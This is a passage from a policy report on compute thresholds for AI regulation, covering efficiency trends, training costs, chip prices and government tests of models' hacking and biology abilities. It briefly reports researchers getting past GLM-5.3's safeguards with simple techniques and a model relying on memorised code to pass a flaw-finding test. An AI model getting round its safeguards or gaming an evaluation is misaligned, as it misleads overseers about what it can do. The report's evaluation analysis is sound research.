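If Byrnes is right about the core method, any catch-up rate near tenfold must come mostly from data and post-training. Epoch AI's review adds that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data would explain this more easily than gains that depend on scale would.

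But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found fast progress. Direct comparisons of datasets also show smaller effects than Millidge's argument would suggest. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large study in which most of the older web datasets were within threefold of one another in efficiency, although the best new one reportedly gave a tenfold gain. Those are one-off gains that took years to develop, so they can't account for a tenfold fall every year. The comparisons also don't measure the effect of distillation or expert-written examples, and nobody seems to have measured the whole effect at the scale of a frontier model.

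How widely the gains spread depends on which kind of data produces them. Gains from private material written by experts may stay with the companies that paid for it, but anyone with access to a strong model can share in gains that come from its outputs.

### Whether a cap would slow the fall

These rates all come from a period when developers could train models as large as they could pay for. If a cap on training compute also slowed the improvement of methods, the cap would not need to fall as fast as these past rates.

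In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, whose work on restraining AI later informs the second view, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute researchers needed to develop each one. Under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, they could still have developed about half. He concluded that caps alone probably wouldn't slow progress dramatically, which supports MIRI's decision to pair its cap with limits on research.

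But counting innovations treats them all as equally valuable. Sanderson and colleagues at the University of Chicago found that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute. In their small experiments, a better way to encode word order improved efficiency only about 1.7-fold. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they measured by 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to transformers. A cap that allowed half of the innovations on Barnett's list could therefore have blocked most of the benefit or almost none of it, depending on which ones it allowed.

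Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Developers who can't train large models don't get the full benefit of methods that work best at scale. They may also overlook such methods, because a design that is excellent at 10^25 FLOP can look ordinary, or even worse than the old one, in a small experiment. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described the opposite problem of many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

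The paper's own experiments, though, suggest that small runs can reveal a good deal. They showed the transformer's steeper improvement in runs below 10^18 FLOP, and the final experiments took three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Gundlach and colleagues already knew which designs to compare, which is much easier than discovering new ones. But MIRI's proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP would allow experiments up to a million times larger, subject to its inspections and research limits. A cap that high would restrict the use of new methods much more than the search for them.

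A cap would probably also do more to slow frontier progress, and the new dangers it could bring, than to slow the fall in compute needed to reproduce abilities that models already have. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models, so those models could still be used to train smaller ones unless the draft's limits on research and post-training prevented it.

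## What a training run costs in money, and how that cost will fall

The number of people who can afford to train a model with a given capability also depends on the price of compute, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to training methods.

### From FLOP to dollars

The hardware method of estimating FLOP also works in reverse, and an hourly price for each chip turns the result into a bill:

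chip-hours = C / (s × u × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × r

The cost of a training run depends on the training compute, the chip's peak speed in operations per second, the share of that peak the developer achieves, and the hourly price of a chip. At 40% of an H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers, each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^25 FLOP then takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about a month on 10,000 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

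Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated half as much, $6.9 million for 10^25, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He also assumed 40% of peak speed and $2 an hour, but he assumed the chips would use 8-bit numbers, which doubles their peak speed. He then added 50% for bugs and failures, which gave him a range of $7–10 million for 10^25 and $70–100 million for 10^26. He predicted that the EU's threshold of 10^25 would catch more companies than its drafters expected, because many had already spent over $10 million on a run.

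Real runs have been slower than Clark assumed. DeepSeek did use 8-bit numbers for much of V3's training, but the chips averaged only 3.4 × 10^14 operations per second each, based on the model's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and its chip-hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million hours on Nvidia's H200 chips for Apertus-70B, a dense model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 operations per chip per second, although the hours may include interruptions.

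| Assumptions | Useful operations per chip per second | Chip-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 40% of peak | 4 × 10^14 | 6.9 million | $2.00 | $14 million |
| Clark: H100, 8-bit, 40% of peak | 8 × 10^14 | 3.5 million | $2.00 | $7 million |
| Clark: the older A100, 60% of peak | 1.9 × 10^14 | 14.8 million | $0.80 | $12 million |
| DeepSeek-V3's speed | 3.4 × 10^14 | 8.1 million | $2.00 | $16 million |
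| Apertus-70B's speed | 2.9 × 10^14 | 9.5 million | $2.00 | $19 million |

The $14 million figure is therefore a better guide than $7 million, and a less experienced team should expect to pay more. The higher figure also fits the little that Anthropic has disclosed. In a note to the writer Ethan Mollick, which Willison reproduces on his blog, the company said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used less than 10^26 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, $30 million buys about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is well below 10^26.

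### Why published costs differ

Cost estimates for the same model can differ twentyfold because people count different things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) puts the final training run of GPT-4 at $40 million. That figure covers electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run, assuming that chips lose about 28% of their value a year as better ones appear. Buying the hardware outright would have cost about $800 million. The hardware kept most of that value after the run, but someone had to pay for it before the run could start.

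Renting chips avoids the cost of buying them, but the rental price includes the owner's profit. When Cottier and colleagues priced frontier runs at public cloud rates, their estimates were about twice as high on average. They think these rates overstate what the leading developers pay, since those companies own their chips or negotiate private deals.

The final run is also only part of the work. Cottier and colleagues estimate from the records of a few models that experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning bring the total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Including this extra compute raises GPT-4's hardware cost from under $40 million to about $90 million. Pay for research staff, including shares in the company, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost of the four models they studied in detail. Hardware made up 47% to 64%, which would put GPT-4's development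 cost between $140 million and $190 million, excluding data and buildings.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented 32-billion-parameter model, shows where some of the extra compute goes. The developers put the model's cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. For one stage of fine-tuning, they tried four settings in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That stage cost about $74,000 at the same price, and three of the four attempts served only to find the best setting. A later stage took several days instead of about 18 hours because the cluster was unstable.

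### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost is DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. The main training stage accounts for $5.328 million of this, teaching the model to handle long texts for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that DeepSeek used its own servers, so it did not actually pay this rent.

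DeepSeek's reported chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to estimate that training a model like V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes a lower price per chip-hour. This check can't rule out a false report, though, because outsiders can verify the size of the model but not the number of tokens used to train it.

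People mainly disagreed about what to compare the $5.6 million with. Many took it to mean that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that this compared the cost of one training run with the budgets of whole companies. Anthropic's comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train 9 to 12 months earlier. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which Amodei valued at about $1 billion, though he couldn't confirm the report. The 2,048 chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of them.

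Amodei also argued that V3 was no cheaper than the usual trend would predict. If the cost of a given ability falls about fourfold a year, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much by then. He judged V3 to be weak enough to account for another factor of two, so a cost one-eighth of Sonnet's would have been normal. Eight times $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits "a few tens of millions". But the argument depends on two of his own guesses and a cost he wouldn't disclose. He also had an interest in the conclusion, as a competitor who was calling for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

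His distinction between the cost of a run and the cost of a company is valid whether or not he is right about the trend. But the cost of the run is more useful for judging how fast abilities spread. DeepSeek published many of its methods, so a later developer doesn't have to repeat all the research behind them. A skilled team with the right data could repeat the final run by renting chips for about $5.6 million, without owning $1 billion worth of them.

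### The most expensive runs and the cheapest copies

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance can fall while companies spend more on training. In Amodei's example, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency cuts those costs to $5 million and $50 million. Amodei expects companies to put all such savings into better models for as long as they can raise the money.

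The record so far supports him. Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten largest of their time by training compute and found that the cost of the final run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. They projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* later put the doubling time at eight months, or 2.8-fold growth a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives annual growth of 3.5-fold in cost and fivefold in training compute. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in cost implies that developers got about 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year.

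The costs of individual models suggest slower growth. The writer Dror Poleg charts the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database. By July 2026 the record was only about ten times GPT-4's cost, which works out to doubling each year. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have multiplied the cost about 65 times. The database covers only some models and may lack the most expensive ones, so it is safer to treat "hundreds of millions of dollars" as a lower bound for the largest runs than as an estimate.

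Matching an old result has meanwhile become very cheap. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in early 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. Seven years later Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, released nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it takes three hours on eight H100s and costs $73.

Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, suggests how this 600-fold fall might break down:

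| Source of the saving | Factor | Does it reduce the FLOP needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware, at 30% a year | 6 | No |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 | Yes |
| Software that makes fuller use of the chips | 2.5 | No |
| Better training data | 8 | Yes |

Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others to see whether his general account of progress could explain the total, and says he didn't check them in detail. A large factor for data seems reasonable, because GPT-2 was trained on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational text.

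If the split is roughly right, the compute needed fell 40-fold over seven years and the price of a useful operation fell 15-fold. That means the compute needed fell about 1.7-fold a year, and the dollar cost, which combines both declines, fell about 2.5-fold a year. The decline in compute is far slower than the catch-up rates measured among recent models. Scale-dependent methods and distillation may explain much of the difference.

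### Chip prices before and during the shortage

Byrnes's figure of 30% a year for hardware is an older estimate from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's newer estimate is that performance per dollar rose 49% a year between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the total computing performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

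These figures measure peak speed, which a training run never reaches. They also use purchase prices, and most chips keep the same price throughout the series, so the figures would not show a later price increase even if Epoch AI extended the series.

Chip rental prices rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a rush to rent chips as demand for AI services jumped. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that, in SemiAnalysis' index, the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per H100, the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run therefore rose from about $12 million to $16 million in five months.

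Older chips normally get cheaper when new ones arrive, but companies that couldn't get the new ones went back to renting the H100. Its rent rose 22% in one month to $3.28 in early September, according to Jeong's (2026) report for the South Korean outlet iNews24, *AI chip shortage makes even Nvidia's old H100 scarce*. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents have risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. These figures come from the trading platform Ornn via Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

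The level of prices is less certain than their direction. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100 according to one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $19 million at the price customers paid and $25 million at the advertised price.

Purchase prices rose as well. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation chip, sold for about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 by August 2026. One cause is a shortage of memory chips, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027. Large companies can secure supplies through long contracts, so the shortage probably hurts small developers most.

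Cottier and colleagues found that energy made up only 2% to 6% of development costs, so even doubling its price would add little to the cost of a run. But a lack of power can delay data centres, and therefore the supply of usable chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. It also finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. At that rate, training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if the largest runs use a rising share of the chips or last longer.

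For renters, then, the amount of compute a dollar could buy fell in 2026. The price of a given capability may still have fallen too. If rents rise 35% in a year while better methods cut the compute needed to a third, the price drops by 55%. The shortage matters more if methods improve slowly, and it may be temporary.

### A $100 million run three years later

A projection has to combine both rates. If P is the price today, h the yearly factor by which a dollar buys more operations, and a the yearly factor by which the compute needed falls, the price after t years is

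P / (h × a)^t

If a model costs $100 million to train today, the cost of matching it in three years depends overwhelmingly on *a*. The table uses the historical rate of threefold a year, Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, and MIRI's highest figure of sixtyfold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Hardware prices flat | Hardware improves 1.3-fold a year | Hardware improves 1.49-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
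| 3-fold | $3.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.1 million |
| 10-fold | $100,000 | $45,500 | $30,000 |
| 60-fold | $463 | $211 | $140 |

The projected cost falls to less than a third if we assume the fastest improvement in hardware prices instead of flat prices, and by a factor of 8,000 if we assume sixtyfold instead of threefold algorithmic progress. At $1.7 million, small companies would be the likely next group to reach the capability, but at $45,500 university groups and determined individuals could reach it too.

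The $211 figure isn't credible. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 FLOP today. If progress cut the compute needed for the same performance sixtyfold each year, then after three years it would take 3.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about ten times what nanochat uses to match GPT-2. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, this is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on 55 billion tokens. For the $211 figure to be right, that model would have to perform as well as one of today's most expensive models.

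MIRI's figure covers only a short period, and some of the savings behind it can be made only once, such as when an imitator avoids a leader's wasted compute, starts distilling from a stronger model, or replaces poor data with good data. Even Scher, who produced the figure, used a lower rate for his own forecast and looked only one year ahead.

The longest comparison also suggests a slower fall. At nanochat's rate of 2.5-fold a year in dollars, matching the $100 million model would cost about $6.5 million after three years. That estimate is probably too high for a frontier model today, because distillation and methods that work best at scale should help more than they helped nanochat. But if the compute needed for GPT-2's abilities had fallen tenfold a year since 2019, with hardware improving at 30% a year, matching GPT-2 would now cost less than a tenth of a cent, far less than nanochat cost.

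Compute would also stop being the main expense long before its cost fell to $211. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median cost of $330,000 a year for each researcher or engineer. At that rate, $45,500 pays for about seven weeks of one person's work, and $211 pays for less than two hours.

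## How much dangerous capability a given amount of compute buys

A cheap copy of a $100 million model should worry a regulator only if the model can do something dangerous. To set a compute threshold well, a legislature would need to know F(A, y), the least training compute with which a developer can produce a specific dangerous ability A using the methods of year y.

Testing a model gives a one-sided answer. If a model trained with C FLOP has the ability, then

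F(A, y) ≤ C

If a tested model lacks a dangerous ability, another developer might still build a model that has it, using the same compute and better data. Tests can therefore show that a compute threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model, but not that it is low enough.

The ability also has to be defined by a specific task, a success rate and the resources the model may use. "Hacking" covers everything from solving a beginner's puzzle to taking over a bank's network, and F could differ enormously between the two.

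### The flagged models

OpenAI grades dangerous abilities as High or Critical under its Preparedness Framework. In biology, High means a model could meaningfully help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. In cybersecurity, High means a model could remove a bottleneck that now limits attacks, for example by attacking reasonably well-defended targets from start to finish. Critical in cybersecurity means, roughly, that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

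The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs its own tests on simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

| Model | Who flagged it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI, July 2025: High in biology | A precaution; OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm |
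| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI, February 2026: High in cybersecurity | Also a precaution |
| Claude Mythos Preview | AISI, April 2026 | The first model to finish "The Last Ones", in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, September 2026: Critical in cybersecurity | In December, AISI reported that it also took over a better-defended network |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also covers shorter exercises that each test one skill. Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level ones, and no model had solved any before April 2025. But the range had no active defenders and didn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

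AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median successful run cost $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

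The test was still easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same test, so the result does show a large change in ability within a few months.

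### The missing numbers

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published the training compute of any of these four models, so each test result shows that an ability exists but not how much compute is enough to produce it.

Training costs put a rough ceiling on how much compute the flagged models used. The $1 billion run that Cottier and colleagues projected for the start of 2027 would buy about 7 × 10^26 FLOP at $14 million per 10^25, or somewhat more on newer chips, so the models probably used less than 10^27. This is too imprecise to judge the legal thresholds. If Mythos Preview took 5 × 10^25 FLOP, California's threshold of 10^26 is already too high to cover a model that can take over a weakly defended network, but if it took 5 × 10^26, the same test gives no reason to lower the threshold.

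AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved after further work. It finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which the earlier version had never finished, in 3 of 10. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can change estimates of what the most advanced AI can do. Even if Anthropic published a compute figure for the model, a regulator would have to know how much compute it had used by the time of each test.

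### What open-weight models reveal

Chinese developers of open-weight models publish more about training, and their technical reports often give the number of active parameters and training tokens, which is enough to estimate training compute with the 6ND formula. Government institutes have tested several of these models for hacking ability.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with older closed models. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI), matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex on 70 short tasks, four months after their release. On the long cyber range it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks after five months, but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't led in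 cybersecurity even when it was new. AISI put the overall gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *GLM-5* (2026) give the figures for an estimate of compute:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 |
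| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The compute figure is for GLM-5, an earlier version of the GLM-5.2 model that AISI tested. If Z.ai made GLM-5.2 by training GLM-5 further, it would have needed nearly 50% more compute to pass 10^25 FLOP, the EU's upper threshold. GLM-5.2 therefore probably stayed below that threshold, yet on short tasks it matched a model that OpenAI had flagged as High in cybersecurity four months earlier.

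This upper bound is the best available value for F. With mid-2026 methods, about 10^25 FLOP or less was probably enough for the hacking skills that GPT-5.3-Codex showed on AISI's short tasks. The estimate leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for any stronger model whose outputs Z.ai may have trained on. It is also weak evidence about the compute needed for sustained attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2 solved none of the long scenarios in one test suite, though it often completed the early stages.

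Findings from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agree with AISI's result on the short tasks. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's and well below that of the strongest American models. On ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for progress in turning known browser flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%.

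DeepSeek-V4-Pro used roughly 40% more pre-training compute than GLM-5 but was worse at hacking than GLM-5.2. Differences in data and post-training can easily outweigh a compute gap of that size, so a compute threshold can't rank models that used similar amounts. It also can't reliably classify them. For example, V4-Pro's estimated compute is only 3% below the EU's upper threshold, and post-training could have put it above that threshold.

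Without training compute figures for the closed models, we also can't convert a gap in months into a gap in compute. If Opus 4.6 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, GLM-5.2 matched it on short tasks four months later with about a third as much. If Opus 4.6 took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, GLM-5.2 needed only about a thirtieth as much. A threefold reduction in four months would be close to the catch-up rates that MIRI's Scher measured, and a thirtyfold reduction would be far above them.

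### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Two newer open-weight models are more capable, but their training compute is harder to estimate. The Decoder reports that a joint British and American test in July found Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to be better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters, according to TechInformed, but the compute formula uses the number active for each token.

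Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argue in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that its cyber capabilities are in the same class as Mythos Preview's. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has chosen to restrict its own model, but their main comparison is still informative. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

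Broader measures put GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index, which combines many hacking tests, and finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood 6 to 7 months earlier, before Mythos Preview. When Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage scenarios, it completed three at least once. In another of Irregular's tests, models look for flaws planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 drew on code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so it may not change the ranking much, but it means the test overstates how well all of them find flaws in unfamiliar software.

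GLM-5.3 has probably reached Mythos Preview's level at some kinds of attack but not others, so F has to be defined for a specific ability. A claim that "Mythos-level hacking" now takes less compute could be true for building an attack from a known browser flaw but false for taking over a network.

The compute needed to reach a given level of general ability also seems to be falling quickly. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash performs about as well as the base version of V4-Pro, although it uses only 8 or 16 billion parameters at a time. Even at 16 billion, it would have needed to train on about 100 trillion tokens to use as much compute as V4-Pro. But these tests covered knowledge, reasoning and coding, and a model can match another on them without matching it at hacking.

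### Biology

The evidence on biology is weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. AISI finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and troubleshooting laboratory work. But those tests measure what a model knows, and a novice would also need practical skill in the laboratory.

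In a mid-2025 trial published in early 2026, a research group called Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either a language model and the internet or the internet alone for laboratory tasks related to those needed for working with viruses. The core series of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with a language model and 6.6% of those without.

With two groups of nearly equal size, those percentages correspond to about four people and five. The trial was therefore unlikely to detect anything but a very large effect on completing the whole series. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that a language model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 2.6. The models may have somewhat reduced the novices' chances of success or more than doubled them.

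Raman and colleagues recommend judging any increase in risk against an appropriate base case, and Active Site did so by letting the control group use the internet. That makes its result better evidence about harm than a model's exam score. But the result is out of date, and no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to exist. It also can't be converted into a value for F, because the developers haven't published the training compute of the models that the novices used.

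Specialised biological models need far less compute than chatbots, which is the most plausible reason the 2023 US executive order gave models trained mainly on genetic or protein sequences their own threshold of 10^23 FLOP. The order did not tie that number to any measured ability. Compute is an especially poor guide to how dangerous these models are because their abilities depend heavily on which sequences they were trained on. Evo 2's developers, for example, deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the large genetic model's training data. A model of the same size, trained on the same amount of data but with those viruses included, would have the same FLOP count.

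### Agreement about ability, disagreement about harm

Two people can accept every test result and still expect very different amounts of harm. A crude formula separates the reasons:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Training compute mainly affects how likely an attempt is to succeed, and only through the model's capabilities. Access limits affect the number of attempts, and defences affect both the chance of success and the damage.

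Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. A user who has the parameters can also train the model to stop refusing. An open model that is slightly weaker than a restricted one can therefore do more harm, even if it took a tenth of the compute to train. Defenders have the months between the restricted release and the open one to prepare, and AISI's study suggests that this period has become shorter.

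The danger posed by a given amount of compute can depend heavily on defence. For example, Mozilla publishes security fixes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 of compute to turn such fixes into attacks that could read files on a user's computer. If Mozilla shortened the delay between publishing a fix and delivering it, the same model would be less dangerous without any change in its ability.

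The argument over Mythos Preview mixed the two kinds of disagreement. Some sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on several tests and that GPT-5.5's release hadn't caused a catastrophe. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) largely answers the first point, which is about ability, by noting that many of those comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models scored near the maximum. On Epoch AI's index, the released version was about 7 months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months.

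The second point is about harm, and no hacking test can settle it. A model may be able to build attacks but never have been used to do so, because its developer blocks them or because criminals find it easier to use stolen passwords. AISI makes a similar distinction about GPT-6 Astra. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an attacker would still have to get into the network and then avoid or outpace its defenders.

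Epoch AI is less sure that Mythos Preview is much better than older models at finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations, including companies that had used it, reported 262% more serious vulnerabilities in May 2026 than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited program, and raised four false alarms.

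A compute threshold addresses some of the concerns behind these disagreements better than others. Someone who thinks GLM-5.2 is dangerous because it can hack has a reason to want a threshold below 10^25, but someone who thinks the danger is that anyone can remove its safeguards has more reason to want rules on releasing parameters, which needn't mention compute.

### The compute needed for far greater dangers

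Nobody can test for superintelligence or for AI that could do all human work, so estimates of F for these abilities are based on analogy. The estimates differ so widely that evidence about present models barely narrows the range.

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published the best-known attempt. She estimated the compute needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her report uses several biological comparisons, or anchors. The lowest counts the work that a human brain does while growing up. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, then over about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds, it does

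10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

The highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is the computation done by every nervous system in the evolutionary line that led to humans. Cotra put most of her weight on anchors between this one and the lowest, which estimate how much training a neural network the size of the brain would need.

Developers have already tested the lowest anchor in its simplest form. DeepSeek-V3 took more than 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and did not transform the world. Cotra had expected this and gave the anchor little weight, because 2020's machine-learning methods learned much less efficiently than people do.

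Later revisions mostly moved the expected danger earlier. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In 2023, Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, used a best guess that training AI to do all the mental work people do would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 methods. If methods at the frontier improved sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, four years of progress would have cut that to about 8 × 10^32 FLOP.

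That is still several million times the compute of a 10^26 run. But if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year and methods improved sixfold a year, developers would close that gap in about five years. The largest run would then cost around $250 billion at $14 million per 10^25 FLOP, so growth may well stop before that point. If Davidson's figure is right, every compute threshold now in law, and the one in MIRI's proposed ban, is far below the amount that would be dangerous.

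Byrnes expects nearly the opposite. He doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence and thinks that researchers will eventually discover a different method, closer to the way the brain learns, which will need very little compute. The brain is his main evidence that such a method can exist. Joe Carlsmith, in another report for Open Philanthropy in 2020, considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second plausible for the brain. At those speeds, 30 years of human learning would take between 10^22 FLOP, which is MIRI's monitoring line, and 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold.

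Most of what an adult knows must be learned within a lifetime, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, far too little to store it. This weakens the argument that evolution's work should be counted too because it shaped the brain a child starts with. Evolution may have supplied a good learning method, and researchers could find one without repeating evolution's search. Such a method may be hard to discover, but that affects when it arrives more than how much compute it will need afterwards.

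If Byrnes is right, today's models are almost no guide to F for superintelligence, because F would drop suddenly when someone found the new method. No one can check his forecast until the method exists. A regulator who took it as certain would have little reason to use a compute threshold.

The answer also depends on how danger is defined. Davidson's 10^36 is for AI that can do all mental work without help, whereas Barnett's definition also covers a model that only helps to develop a dangerous one. Part of the disagreement between MIRI and those who expect much larger runs is therefore about what counts as dangerous.

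## Whether training compute still decides what a model can do

Comparing two models by training compute makes sense only if both totals cover the same kinds of work. Until 2024 this hardly mattered, because pre-training took almost all of the compute. Developers now spend far more on later training, teach models with the outputs of other models, and let finished models reason at length before answering. All of these can make a model more capable without a larger pre-training run.

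### Why GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5

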